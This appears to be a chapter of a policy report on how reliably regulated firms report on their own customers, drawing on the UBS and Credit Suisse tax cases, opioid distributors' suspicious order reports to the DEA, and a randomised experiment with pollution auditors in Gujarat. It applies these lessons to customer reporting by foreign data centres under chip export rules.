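An outside auditor checked each bank in the second and fifth years of its agreement. The bank chose and paid the auditor, though the IRS could reject its choice. Researchers have since tested this conflict of interest in experiments on factory auditors. *Tax Compliance* (2007), a review for Congress by the Government Accountability Office, explains that the auditor only ran specific tests, written by the IRS, on a sample of accounts and reported the results. The auditor gave no opinion on whether the bank was complying overall, and the IRS never saw the raw files. A full audit would have cost more, and banks might have refused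 to join.

Auditors also had no duty to follow up signs of fraud. IRS officials gave GAO several reasons. The banks were in about 70 countries, each with its own definition of fraud, and in some of them suspicion alone could close a business while the authorities investigated. The negotiations that set up the programme had also ruled out any test that required professional judgement.

After the 2002 round of audits, the IRS ordered further tests at about 18 percent of the banks. It took 35 banks to the final stage and asked two to leave the programme. Over the programme's first seven years, 549 banks lost their status because they filed neither an audit report nor a request to be excused from one. The IRS could easily spot a missing report, but it was much less likely to spot a misleading one that looked in order.

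GAO still thought the programme gave more assurance than the alternative, because American firms that sent income abroad could accept a foreign customer's own statement of identity. This seems right for honest mistakes.

A foreign data centre with American chips is in much the same position as these banks were. Its operator wants to keep buying an American product, American officials have no routine right to inspect it, and its own country's laws may stop it from handing over customer data. The banks also did not have to report accounts that held no American securities, and similarly, data centres need not report customers below the computing threshold in the November 2026 rule. The United States had more leverage over the banks, because every dividend passed through an American firm that could withhold part of it, whereas a delivered chip generates no such payments. The November rule is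 stricter on ownership, since it looks through a customer to its ultimate parent company, which the banks' programme did not do, and UBS took advantage of that gap.

### How UBS kept accounts out

UBS, the largest bank in Switzerland, joined the reporting programme in 2001. Its American clients could either let the bank report them by name or stop holding American securities. That year they sold more than $2 billion of these securities, and UBS kept their accounts open and helped them reinvest in assets it did not have to report. About 250 other clients set up companies, trusts or foundations in places such as Panama, Liechtenstein and the British Virgin Islands, and opened new accounts in those names. UBS treated these entities as foreign customers, although it knew from its own identity checks that Americans owned them. The programme required banks to identify the real owners but did not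 require them to use this information in their tax reports.

*Tax Haven Banks and U.S. Tax Compliance* (2009), the record of a hearing on the case by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, includes an internal UBS memo from July 2000. In it, UBS staff passed on a law firm's advice that recommending offshore companies to clients as a way around the form could be a crime. They added that UBS might lose its status if an audit in 2003 found that it had systematically helped clients avoid the rules. They proposed suggesting that clients seek outside advice and offering them a list of approved firms. The prospect of an audit did affect UBS's behaviour, but mainly by leading it to put outside advisers between itself and its clients.

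In 2008 UBS estimated that it had about 20,000 Swiss accounts for American clients, holding $17.9 billion. Only about 1,000 of them, or one in twenty, were declared to the IRS. An internal report from 2004 had counted about 52,000 account relationships with American residents who had not signed the form. Some clients had several accounts, so the number of people is uncertain.

| Swiss accounts of American clients, in Swiss francs | Declared | Undeclared |
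|---|---|---|
| Assets | 2.6 billion | about 18 billion |
| Net new money, year to date | loss of 333 million | gain of over 1.3 billion |
| Revenue, year to date | 22 million | 181 million |

UBS earned about 1 percent on undeclared assets and 0.85 percent on declared ones, so secrecy added only a little to its revenue per franc. Secrecy mattered far more in attracting money, since clients were putting new funds into undeclared accounts and withdrawing money from declared ones.

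The Senate investigators concluded in 2008 that these practices did not technically violate UBS's agreement with the IRS. Prosecutors took a harsher view of the shell companies, and in 2009 UBS admitted to taking part in a scheme to defraud the United States. The auditors were unlikely to catch either practice. Accounts without American securities fell outside the programme, and a Panamanian company with a properly completed form looked like any other foreign customer. Even if an auditor had found the American owner in the identity file, the agreement did not clearly require the bank to report him.

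### The whistleblower and the summons

Bradley Birkenfeld, an American who worked as a private banker for UBS in Geneva from 2001 to 2005, gave documents and testimony to the Senate investigators in 2007. He described sales trips to the United States, annual targets for new American money and training in how to avoid surveillance. He had also helped a property developer, Igor Olenicoff, hide $200 million, and he pleaded guilty to conspiracy in June 2008. Another insider had exposed LGT a few months earlier by giving tax authorities data on about 1,400 of its clients. LGT had not disclosed to the IRS any of the accounts that the Senate investigators examined.

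An insider knows which files matter and what the managers intended, which an auditor's sample is unlikely to show. But few insiders have a good reason to come forward. A judge sentenced Birkenfeld to 40 months in prison, and prosecutors said he had held back his dealings with Olenicoff. In 2012 the IRS paid him $104 million under a 2006 law that gives informants 15 to 30 percent of what the government recovers in large cases. Liechtenstein issued an arrest warrant for the man who exposed LGT. An engineer at a foreign data centre could face similar trouble at home, and at a small provider only a few people may know who the main customer really is. Regulators also can't count on a whistleblower turning up, and UBS had kept accounts out of the programme for about six years before Birkenfeld talked.

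Birkenfeld could describe the business but not name thousands of clients. On 1 July 2008 a federal judge let the IRS serve UBS with a "John Doe" summons. The Justice Department's *Federal Judge Approves IRS Summons for UBS Swiss Bank Account Records* (2008) explains that the government uses such a summons to get information about people whose identities it does not know. Switzerland urged the United States to use the two countries' tax treaty instead. Swiss officials had generally answered treaty requests only about named taxpayers who had actively deceived the authorities, for instance by falsifying a document, and hiding an account did not count as deception. Six months after the American request, they had cleared 12 accounts for release but delivered none.

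In a settlement on 18 February 2009, UBS agreed to pay $780 million, close its undeclared American accounts and hand over some names at once, according to the Justice Department's *UBS Enters into Deferred Prosecution Agreement*. The Swiss president put the number of names at 250 to 300. The next day the US government sued for the rest, which the Justice Department's *United States Asks Court to Enforce Summons* estimated at up to 52,000 customers. The two governments reached a compromise in August. The IRS dropped the lawsuit but kept the right to revive it, and Switzerland agreed to process a treaty request covering about 4,450 accounts.

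The payment was large but not especially punitive. The SEC (2009), the American securities regulator, counted $380 million of it as disgorgement, or surrendered profits, and $400 million as tax-related payments. Senator Carl Levin, who chaired the hearing, said the second sum was back taxes and interest that UBS should have withheld. If so, UBS gave back its gains, paid what it already owed and lost little more in cash, which would hardly deter a bank that thought it might escape discovery. UBS also had a big American business to protect, but for years that did not stop it.

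The clients now had a stronger reason to confess. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Discloses Terms of Agreement with Swiss Government Regarding UBS*, a client who came forward in time paid the back taxes with interest, an extra 20 percent of those taxes, and 20 percent of the account's highest value. A client whom the IRS found first could lose up to 50 percent of the account for each undeclared year. On a $1 million account, the penalty was $200,000 for those who came forward and up to $500,000 a year for those who were caught, and clients could not be sure whose names the IRS would get.

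### New penalties for foreign banks

The Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act, which Congress passed in March 2010, requires foreign banks to report Americans' accounts, even those that hold no American securities, and to name Americans who own more than 10 percent of a foreign company with an account. A bank that refuses to take part loses 30 percent of certain payments it receives from the United States, including interest and dividends on its own investments. The IRS can impose this without finding any hidden accounts, because it knows which banks have not registered. An equivalent rule for chips would cut off new supplies to any operator that refused to report on its tenants.

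The penalty does much less to deter a bank that registers and then files false or incomplete reports. To catch such a bank, the IRS has to compare its reports with another record, such as the customers' own tax returns. The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration found in 2018 that the IRS had spent nearly $380 million on the system and was still not ready to enforce it, partly because many bank reports lacked the tax numbers needed for matching.

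The Justice Department dealt with past conduct through the Swiss Bank Program, launched in August 2013. Banks not already under criminal investigation could avoid prosecution by confessing, describing their American business and paying a share of the peak value of their undeclared American accounts. The share was 20 percent for accounts that existed in August 2008, 30 percent for those opened over the next seven months and 50 percent for those opened after February 2009, by which time the UBS settlement had warned every bank. Eighty banks signed agreements and paid more than $1.3 billion.

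Two of the terms improved the information the government received. Banks could reduce the penalty by showing that a client had declared the account or had come forward at the bank's urging, which gave banks a financial reason to persuade customers to disclose. Banks also had to report where the money went when a client closed an account. The government could then look for the same transfer at the receiving bank, which gave it a second record of a customer whom the receiving bank might not have reported.

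### Disclosures after the crackdown

Johannesen, Langetieg and colleagues (2020), in *Taxing Hidden Wealth*, used confidential IRS data to measure how American taxpayers responded to the enforcement that began in 2008. Americans whose foreign accounts together exceed $10,000 must file a yearly form listing them. The researchers compared the surge in first-time filers after the crackdown with the earlier trend, and followed the income that the new filers reported on their tax returns.

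Enforcement led an estimated 50,000 people to disclose accounts worth around $100 billion, or $2 million each on average. It also raised reported investment income by an estimated $2 billion to $4 billion a year, and tax revenue by $0.6 billion to $1.2 billion. Most of these people began to file without using the official disclosure programmes or admitting to earlier evasion. Many of the accounts were in well-known tax havens, which suggests that the surge was not only due to honest people learning about an obscure form.

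The study does not measure what share of hidden wealth came to light, because it cannot count the people who stayed hidden or moved their money into assets that nobody reports. The surge also began years before the 2010 law took effect in 2014, so it is better evidence that clients respond to a real risk of exposure than that foreign banks began reporting honestly.

### Credit Suisse's two guilty pleas

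Credit Suisse, then the second-largest Swiss bank, was already under investigation and so could not join the Swiss Bank Program. In May 2014 it pleaded guilty to helping Americans file false tax returns and agreed to pay $2.6 billion, more than three times what UBS had paid. It also promised to close the accounts of clients who would not comply with American tax law.

In May 2025 a Credit Suisse company pleaded guilty again, this time to conspiring to hide more than $4 billion from the IRS in at least 475 accounts. The conspiracy ran from 2010 to about 2021, continuing for some seven years after the first plea. Bankers falsified records, processed paperwork for fictitious donations, and handled more than $1 billion without documents showing that the owners paid their taxes. The bank also admitted to holding undeclared American accounts in Singapore, containing more than $2 billion, between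 2014 and 2023.

The first penalty may still have done some good, since Credit Suisse had more than 22,000 American clients in Switzerland in 2006 and only 475 accounts remained. But those accounts averaged over $8 million, and a bank has the most reason to protect clients of that size. The second penalty was about $511 million, at most 13 percent of the $4 billion in those accounts. Banks with no previous conviction had paid at least 20 percent under the Swiss Bank Program, before reductions for accounts their clients had declared.

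Outsiders and former employees again supplied much of the evidence. Former employees had told the Senate Finance Committee about hidden accounts, and the committee reported in 2023 that Credit Suisse had broken its plea agreement. UBS took over the failing bank in June 2023, found the Singapore accounts while combining the two businesses, froze some of them and reported them to the Justice Department. UBS may have learned from its own case. It also had much less to lose by reporting than Credit Suisse, because the misconduct predated its ownership and early disclosure was likely to reduce the penalty it inherited.

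## Drug distributors that reported suspicious orders

The IRS needed an insider to learn about UBS's hidden accounts because it had no record of its own to compare with the bank's reports. The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which polices both prescription and illegal drugs, did have such a record. Drug wholesalers had to tell it which pharmacy orders looked suspicious and also send it details of every shipment of oxycodone and hydrocodone, the painkillers at the centre of the opioid epidemic. For years, the agency seldom compared the two sets of reports.

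### The duty to report

Wholesale distributors buy drugs from manufacturers and deliver them to pharmacies. Three of them, McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen (now Cencora), control about 85 percent of the American supply. A regulation under the Controlled Substances Act requires each distributor to run a system for spotting suspicious orders and to report them to the local DEA office "when discovered". Suspicious orders include those of unusual size or frequency and those that depart substantially from a normal pattern. A distributor must not ship an order that it has judged suspicious.

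Pharmacies pay the distributors, so a distributor that reports and blocks an order loses the sale and may lose the customer to a rival. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Red Flags and Warning Signs Ignored* (2018), an investigation of painkiller shipments to West Virginia, describes a "revolving door" of suppliers. AmerisourceBergen dropped Tug Valley Pharmacy in 2009 after reporting 36 suspicious orders in one month, and McKesson accepted it as a customer in 2015. Another pharmacy, Family Discount, found a new supplier in 2015 soon after two distributors dropped it, even though it admitted that one of them had objected to how much hydrocodone it ordered.

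The DEA began meeting distributors in 2005 to explain their duties, and sent all of them three letters in 2006 and 2007. In the last letter, it warned that monthly lists of large orders, sent after the drugs had left the warehouse, would not satisfy the rule. It also said that it did not approve any company's reporting system.

### Limits that rose with the orders

Distributors mostly rely on thresholds, which cap the doses of a drug that a pharmacy can buy in a month. McKesson introduced a cap of 8,000 doses for each of four drugs in 2007, but did not block orders above it until 2008, when it also gave each pharmacy its own limits. Under its 2013 policy, McKesson based those limits on what the pharmacy had bought over the previous 12 months, and the pharmacy could ask for higher ones. A pharmacy that had long bought too much would therefore start with a high limit.

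In June 2008, Cardinal raised the hydrocodone limit for Hurley Drug Company, a pharmacy in a West Virginia town of about 3,000 people, five times in two weeks. The limit rose fifteenfold to 155,000 doses a month, and Cardinal's files contain no reason for any of the increases. The pharmacy stayed below the new limit for almost three years, so its orders never triggered a review. When Cardinal finally reconsidered the account, it cut the limit to 66,501 doses.

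Cardinal's 2008 policy had its sales team help evaluate orders that exceeded a threshold. Investigators believed that McKesson used higher limits as a sales tool. McKesson denied this in Fry's (2017) Fortune article on the case, *Following the Pills*, saying that only its regulatory staff could raise a limit and that their pay had never depended on sales of controlled drugs.

### McKesson's warehouse in Aurora

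In May 2008 McKesson agreed to pay $13.25 million to settle claims that several of its warehouses had failed to report suspicious orders. Prosecutors said that three of them had filled hundreds of such orders for pharmacies involved in illegal internet sales, even after DEA officials had warned the company in person. McKesson admitted no wrongdoing but promised a new monitoring programme. One of the warehouses involved was in Aurora, Colorado.

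Over the next five years, the Aurora warehouse processed more than 1.6 million orders for controlled drugs and reported 16 of them as suspicious, according to the Justice Department's *McKesson Agrees to Pay Record $150 Million Settlement*. All 16 came from one pharmacy that McKesson had already stopped supplying. The warehouse did not report Platte Valley Family Pharmacy, whose orders for one strength of oxycodone grew almost sixteenfold between 2008 and 2011. The pharmacy's manager had run another pharmacy that was involved in the 2008 case, and he later went to prison for 15 years for his part in an oxycodone ring.

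The DEA's *McKesson Agrees To Pay Record $150 Million Settlement* (2017) describes how the government thought the warehouse had avoided reporting suspicious orders. Staff raised a pharmacy's limit when it asked, or unprompted when they saw the pharmacy getting close. They set some initial limits so high that the pharmacy would never reach them. The reasons they accepted for increases included the Fourth of July and the closure of a nearby pharmacy years earlier.

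McKesson said in its defence that it looked for suspicious customers rather than suspicious orders. It investigated a pharmacy, stopped supplying it if the investigation confirmed the suspicion, and then sent the DEA some sample orders. Because McKesson reported only former customers, the reports cost it no revenue. This removed most of the conflict of interest, but only because the reports were held back until they could no longer stop the shipments. McKesson also said it had explained the plan to the DEA in 2008 and heard no objection. The House committee could not verify this and thought the plan contradicted the plain text of the regulation.

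Investigators were drawn to Aurora because it reported so few suspicious orders. Binance had also reported nothing, but it had never registered with FinCEN. The DEA, by contrast, knew how large the Aurora warehouse was and had punished McKesson over it before. Even so, nearly five years passed before agents arrived with a warrant in March 2013. Between June and November of that year, the warehouse reported 2,447 suspicious orders and dropped more than 20 pharmacies. Many of these orders were months or years old, so the total can't be used to calculate a monthly rate, but it shows how many suspicious orders McKesson could have found in its own files.

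In January 2017 McKesson agreed to pay $150 million and acknowledged that it had failed to report orders it should have caught. It also had to suspend sales of controlled drugs from warehouses in four states for several years, hire an independent monitor, and stop giving its sales department the final say over thresholds. Fry reports an estimate that oxycodone and hydrocodone products accounted for about $2.9 billion of McKesson's revenue in 2015. The fine was about 5 percent of that revenue but a much larger share of the profit, because wholesalers keep only a small part of each sale.

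### West Virginia

McKesson filed no suspicious order reports on West Virginia pharmacies until 1 August 2013, less than five months after the Aurora inspection. The House Energy and Commerce Committee published McKesson's own figures, which show how many orders the company could have reported.

| Year | Oxycodone and hydrocodone orders blocked but not reported | Suspicious orders reported | Doses of the two drugs shipped |
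|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 322 | 0 | 22.8 million |
| 2010 | 234 | 0 | 22.2 million |
| 2011 | 221 | 0 | 24.9 million |
| 2012 | 541 | 0 | 26.4 million |
| 2013 | 316 (to July) | 992 (from August) | 27.9 million |
| 2014 | | 3,346 | 32.0 million |
| 2015 | | 2,603 | 40.7 million |
| 2016 | | 1,954 | 36.5 million |

The blocked orders should have been the easiest to report, because McKesson had already identified them and given up the sales. But the pharmacies that placed them were still customers and could order again the next month, and a report might have led to an investigation of those pharmacies.

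McKesson's shipments kept growing after the reports began, and were 46 percent higher in 2015 than in 2013. The growth does not prove that the reports were useless, because McKesson may have won customers from other distributors.

Before 2008, McKesson over-reported defensively, sending local DEA offices long monthly printouts of every order over a certain size. It told the committee that some offices asked it to stop because the lists were jamming their fax machines and were of no use. The company then switched to reporting almost nothing.

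### The shipment records the DEA already had

Manufacturers and distributors also report their transactions in the most tightly controlled drugs to a DEA database called ARCOS, the Automation of Reports and Consolidated Orders System. It receives reports of about 90 million transactions a year. Distributors have little reason to leave out a sale, because they must report sales to every customer and don't have to accuse anyone. Manufacturers report what they sell to distributors, so a distributor that hid its own sales would appear to be stockpiling drugs.

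Officials could have found missing reports of suspicious orders fairly easily by ranking pharmacies by the doses they received, picking out those far above their neighbours, and checking whether any distributor had reported them. Sav-Rite Pharmacy No. 1 in Kermit, West Virginia, a town of 406 people, was an obvious candidate. Distributors sent it more than 13 million doses of hydrocodone and oxycodone between 2006 and 2012. Four Rite Aid pharmacies in the same area each received between 1.5 and 2.7 million doses over a longer period, 2006 to 2016.

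In 2007 McKesson alone shipped Sav-Rite an average of 9,650 hydrocodone pills a day, which was 36 times McKesson's own limit and about 24 pills for every resident of Kermit. McKesson's file on the pharmacy contained one document, the owner's declaration that he filled only legitimate prescriptions. Robert Patterson, then acting head of the DEA, told Congress in 2018 that the raw data alone would have revealed the shipments.

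DEA officials gave the committee several reasons for not looking. Before 2010 the system was largely manual, and companies submitted many errors that they did not have to fix until their next report, often three months later. Staff spent more time correcting the data than analysing it, and mostly used it to strengthen a case after a tip or undercover work had identified a suspect.

These problems only partly explain the failure. In late 2005 DEA officials used that October's ARCOS figures to question McKesson about its sales to six internet pharmacies in Florida, so they could get useful answers from the data within weeks when they had a question. The agency also had only two investigators of diverted prescription drugs in West Virginia in 2006, when it was one of the two states with the highest overdose death rate.

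The law also gave ARCOS a secondary role. In 2007 Southwood Pharmaceuticals, a distributor, argued that its ARCOS filings made up for missing suspicious order reports. The DEA rejected the argument because investigators needed prompt warnings, and shipment data arrived only after each reporting period ended. This was fair, but it meant the agency's early leads depended on the judgement of companies that profited from the orders.

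The public saw the detailed records only in July 2019, when a federal judge in Ohio released those for 2006 to 2012. The Washington Post and the owner of the Charleston Gazette-Mail, a West Virginia newspaper, had gone to court for them. The records showed that companies had shipped about 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills in those seven years, and that the annual number had risen from 8.4 billion to 12.6 billion.

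By then the DEA itself had begun to search the data. It began ranking the largest buyers around 2010, and a new online system in 2015 flagged errors as companies filed. Between January 2016 and June 2018 the agency identified 160 distributors that had shipped "potentially excessive amounts" of opioids and 7,680 pharmacies that had bought them. These are only flags, and some of the pharmacies presumably had good reasons for their orders. But the agency's analysis of 80 million transactions in early 2018 produced 366 leads, and field offices opened active investigations into 188 of them.

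### What the inspector general found

The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts* (2019) shows that the DEA also neglected the suspicious order reports it did receive. The agency built a central database for them in 2008. About 1,400 manufacturers and distributors were required to report, but the database held reports from only eight, all of which had signed agreements with the DEA after breaking its rules. The other companies sent their reports to field offices, as the regulation required. When the inspectors asked for these reports at several offices, staff could not find them. One manager called the central database a "joke", and field staff had no access to it until 2017.

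The inspectors found other weaknesses. The DEA often had to wait a full year for complete ARCOS data because some companies filed quarterly. The database did not cover tramadol, a weaker opioid that Florida's medical examiners had found in hundreds of people who died of overdoses. Companies did not have to explain why they considered an order suspicious, so an investigator might receive only a pharmacy's name and a quantity.

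The agency was also slow to act on what it knew. It limits how much of each drug manufacturers may produce, and its 2013 limit for oxycodone was more than four times the 2002 limit. Its strongest tool is an order that immediately stops a pharmacy, doctor or distributor from handling controlled drugs. It issued 58 of these orders in the 2011 fiscal year and five in 2015. Sav-Rite No. 1 kept its licence for more than two years after agents raided its owner's other pharmacy in 2009, and received another one to two million doses in that time.

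With complete shipment records, the DEA should have been very likely to catch a distributor that failed to report suspicious orders. But that depended on someone comparing the records with the reports, and distributors' years of experience suggested that nobody did. Likewise, a government registry of advanced chips would deter cloud providers from hiding customers only if officials had the staff and a standing duty to check the providers' reports against it.

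The reports and records did help after the fact. The inspectors noted that most major cases against distributors relied heavily on suspicious order reports or their absence. But penalties could come years too late to stop the pills, as when a 2017 fine followed shipments made in 2008.

### Pooling the distributors' data

Even an honest distributor can see only its own sales. Suppose three distributors each allow a pharmacy 8,000 doses of a drug a month. The pharmacy can buy 24,000 without exceeding any distributor's limit, much as a cloud customer can split its work among several providers. The DEA told distributors in 2006 that buying the same drug from several of them was a warning sign, but gave them no way to detect it. In 2018 it introduced a tool that showed a distributor how many other companies had recently sold a drug to a prospective customer.

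The national opioid settlement, which took effect on 2 April 2022, went further. McKesson, Cardinal and AmerisourceBergen, which still disputed the allegations, agreed to pay state and local governments up to about $21 billion and to fund a clearinghouse that pools their data. Each distributor will have to consider the others' shipments as well as its own when it looks for suspicious orders, according to the settlement's official website. In the example, each of the three would see the full 24,000 doses. States that joined the settlement can use the data for their own investigations.

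The clearinghouse is also meant to collect pharmacies' dispensing records. The *Distributor Settlement Agreement* (2022) lists the drug, quantity and date, how the patient paid, the patient's identifying number and postcode, and the prescriber's name and address. These details could expose a pharmacy whose customers pay cash and travel for hours to see the same doctor, even if its total orders look normal. The companies pay for the system, but an outside monitor oversees how they carry out the settlement. The law firm Venable (2023) announced in March 2023 that its partner Michael Bresnick would be the monitor.

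Progress seems to have been slow. The search for a company to build the clearinghouse began in May 2022, and the distributors had told their customers to expect it about a year after the settlement took effect. In August 2026 a page on McKesson's website still said that the clearinghouse "will be used" to collect and analyse data. The page is undated and may be out of date, but there is no public sign that pooled data has yet exposed a pharmacy splitting its orders.

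The settlement's rules on thresholds took effect, with mixed results. AmerisourceBergen (2022) warned pharmacies that it would flag more orders and automatically cancel and report them. The Congressional Research Service noted in February 2025 that some pharmacies had reportedly become hesitant to order buprenorphine, a drug that treats opioid addiction. Papers of the California State Board of Pharmacy (2025) include complaints from doctors and pharmacists that distributors were delaying or suspending orders of such medicines because of the settlement. The DEA responded that the law sets no thresholds, and urged distributors to check that theirs were not keeping patients from treatment.

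Distributors face heavy penalties for shipping too much and hardly any for shipping too little, so they have good reason to be overcautious, which harms patients. Pooled dispensing records might reduce mistakes by helping distributors distinguish a pharmacy that serves an addiction clinic from one that supplies dealers. Distributors began cancelling more orders before they had those records.

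## Factory auditors and vehicle testers paid by those they inspect

Customers paid both the banks and drug distributors that failed to report on them and those that reported properly, so scandals alone can't show how much the payment matters. A team of economists ran a fair test on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat in 2009 and 2010. They changed how some auditors were hired and paid, left the rest alone, and checked both groups' reports against the truth. Their study is the strongest evidence that reports become more honest when the firms being inspected no longer choose and pay the inspector.

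### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board regulates about 20,000 industrial plants. In 1996 the state's High Court introduced India's first system of private environmental audits, because the board's own inspections did not seem to be enforcing pollution limits. Plants with high pollution potential had to hire an auditor every year. The auditor spent about a day at the plant in each of three seasons, sampled its wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to both the plant and the board.

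*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes safeguards that looked thorough. Each audit team needed four qualified members and a new certificate every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could keep a client for no more than three years in a row. The board could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. If a plant filed no report, the board could close it or cut off its water and electricity.

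But the plant chose the auditor, agreed a price and paid, much as Swiss banks hired their own auditors under the Qualified Intermediary programme. A proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly 800 dollars), including the laboratory work. Plants paid 24,000 on average, and people in the trade said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the samples a proper audit required.

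The board considered the audit reports too unreliable to use and gave them little more than a formal review. Industry sued to have the audits abolished because the board never followed up on them, but it lost the case.

### Four changes to the audits

The researchers worked with the board on all 473 plants that needed this type of audit in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. Most were textile factories. The researchers randomly chose 233 plants to move to a new system for two years and left the other 240 in the old one.

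| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Payment | The plant paid a price it had negotiated | A central pool paid a fixed 45,000 rupees |
| Checks on readings | Almost none | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees an audit |

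The researchers raised the money for the pool themselves. They set the fee to cover the cost of an average audit plus a small margin, and more audit firms applied than they needed.

For the back-checks, college staff arrived unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same places with the same methods. Auditors knew that one reading in five would be back-checked, but not which ones. In the first year the researchers announced no penalty for inaccurate readings, though auditors might well have expected to lose the work because of them.

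In the second year they scored each auditor. For every pollutant, they subtracted the back-check reading from the auditor's reading and divided the result by the standard deviation of the back-checks, a measure of how widely those readings vary. If the auditor reported 140, the college found 200 and the standard deviation was 100, the score was −0.6. They averaged the scores across pollutants, giving air and water equal weight. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average was still 45,000, so the bonuses did not raise the total cost.

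Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced back-checks at a sample of plants in the old system. They did not pass these results to the board or use them to set anyone's pay. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports with what the plants released under both systems.

### Readings just below the limit

The legal limit for suspended particles in boiler smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met it, and 73 percent of their readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. At the same plants, the colleges found 19 percent of readings in that range and 59 percent above the limit.

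The auditors' readings bunched below the limit, but the colleges' readings did not. Both would have bunched if plants had spent just enough on filters to comply, or if officials had set the limit at a level that most plants already met. Auditors evidently invented numbers that would pass without looking too good. Some did so even for plants whose pollution was far below the limit, probably because inventing a number costs less than measuring one.

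The same pattern held for the other air and water pollutants.

| Share of all readings within the legal limit | Auditors reported | Back-checkers found | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 85 percent | 56 percent | 29 points |
| New system | 67 percent | 62 percent | 5 points |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Some auditors still misreported their results, since 39 percent of their particle readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14 percent of the back-checks.

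The same audit firms reported differently depending on who had hired them, so the change did not come from hiring better auditors. In 2010, 15 of the 34 firms worked under both systems at once. Their readings were about 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants the researchers had assigned to them than at plants that had chosen them.

Export officials could also look for bunching. A cluster of customers renting the equivalent of 700 H100 chips, just under the November 2026 rule's threshold, would be worth investigating. It would not prove that anyone had lied, because a customer may lawfully rent less than the threshold. Only a separate check of who owns those customers could show whether anyone had.

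### Pollution after honest reports

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups and found that it was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average in the new system. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the economists' research network, puts the reduction at 28 percent. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the highest 1 percent of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

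The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution, and the board's penalties explain why. When its inspectors found a reading up to one and a half times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the utilities in less than 10 percent of cases. When a reading was more than ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70 percent of cases. Plants that were slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report, so they did not change. Similarly, an accurate report on a cloud customer would change little if officials usually let such cases pass.

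The researchers estimated that the new system cost about 1,300 dollars a plant and that the benefits of lower pollution were worth 7,300 dollars. The benefit figure is tentative because it relies on borrowed estimates of pollution's harm that may not apply to Gujarat.

### What the experiment cannot separate

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as one package because 473 plants were too few to test each one separately. They argue that the changes depend on each other. An auditor could take a higher fee and still invent the readings if nobody checked them. Back-checks would do less if plants could still hire the most lenient auditor, and random assignment would fail if the fee didn't cover the cost of sampling.

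There is weaker evidence on the separate parts. Reported pollution in the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began, while reports in the old system stayed flat. This suggests that the bonuses had an effect of their own, provided that nothing else changed then. Back-checks also seemed to matter, because auditors who had recently had one at an old-system plant became more accurate at old-system plants, even though those plants still chose and paid them.

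The second result is tentative, but it matters more for cloud computing. No government will assign customers to cloud providers at random or pay their bills from a central pool. A government could assign and pay the firms that verify customers' identities this way, and it could back-check a random sample of their work. If back-checks help even where the customer still pays, a regulator can improve providers' reports without changing how providers are chosen and paid.

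The experiment also had limitations. Auditors arranged their visits in advance, so plants under either system could run their filters properly on the day of the audit. About 30 percent of plants filed no audit in a given year, and the dirtiest plants in the old system seem to have been the most likely to skip it. The experiment's two years may also have been too short to show whether auditors would eventually start bribing the back-checkers.

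### The reform since 2015

The board's leaders approved a revised scheme in 2012 and put it into force in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which funds evaluations of development programmes and helped pay for this one. The scheme included random assignment of auditors, a preset fee and rechecks by academic auditors. According to J-PAL, software now picks the auditor, so plants, auditors and officials have no say in the match. Plants pay for their audits again, but the fee is fixed, so they can't use it to bargain for a better result.

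3ie does not list pay for accuracy among the changes, but a similar incentive may have survived. ATIRA, a textile research association that works as an auditor, tells clients that the board decides how many plants each auditor gets, based partly on quality and integrity. An accurate auditor would then earn more by getting more plants to audit. The board was still assigning auditors at random in 2020, according to a notice in Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020).

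India's national audit office, the Comptroller and Auditor General, examined the audit reports of 26 large plants for 2017 to 2019 in *Other important issues*, a chapter of its 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat. Chimney readings by the plants' auditors did not match the board's inspection records or the data from automatic monitors where plants had them. Only six reports calculated a plant's total emissions, five of them incorrectly, and the board had not asked the auditors about the missing figures. The board also kept the reports from the public. The office concluded that these failings defeated the purpose of the scheme.

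A mismatch does not prove that an auditor lied, because emissions vary from day to day and the office did not say whose readings were lower. Its sample was also small and consisted of very large plants such as refineries and power stations, whereas the experiment covered small and medium ones. The findings still suggest that the board made little use of its second measurements.

The board was also short of staff. Between 2007–08 and 2019–20, the number of permits it had issued under the main pollution laws more than tripled, from 9,251 to 30,964. The number of samples it analysed rose by only a quarter, from about two per permit to fewer than one. In 2018 the state government abolished 223 of the board's 728 posts. Rechecking takes staff every year, whereas random assignment cost almost nothing to continue once the software existed.

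Other Indian authorities have copied parts of the idea. In the eastern state of Odisha, the pollution board picks auditors at random from its panel, under an order by OSPCB (2017). The order also exempts a middle category of polluting plants from routine inspection if they file a yearly audit, which removes inspections that officials could have compared with the audits.

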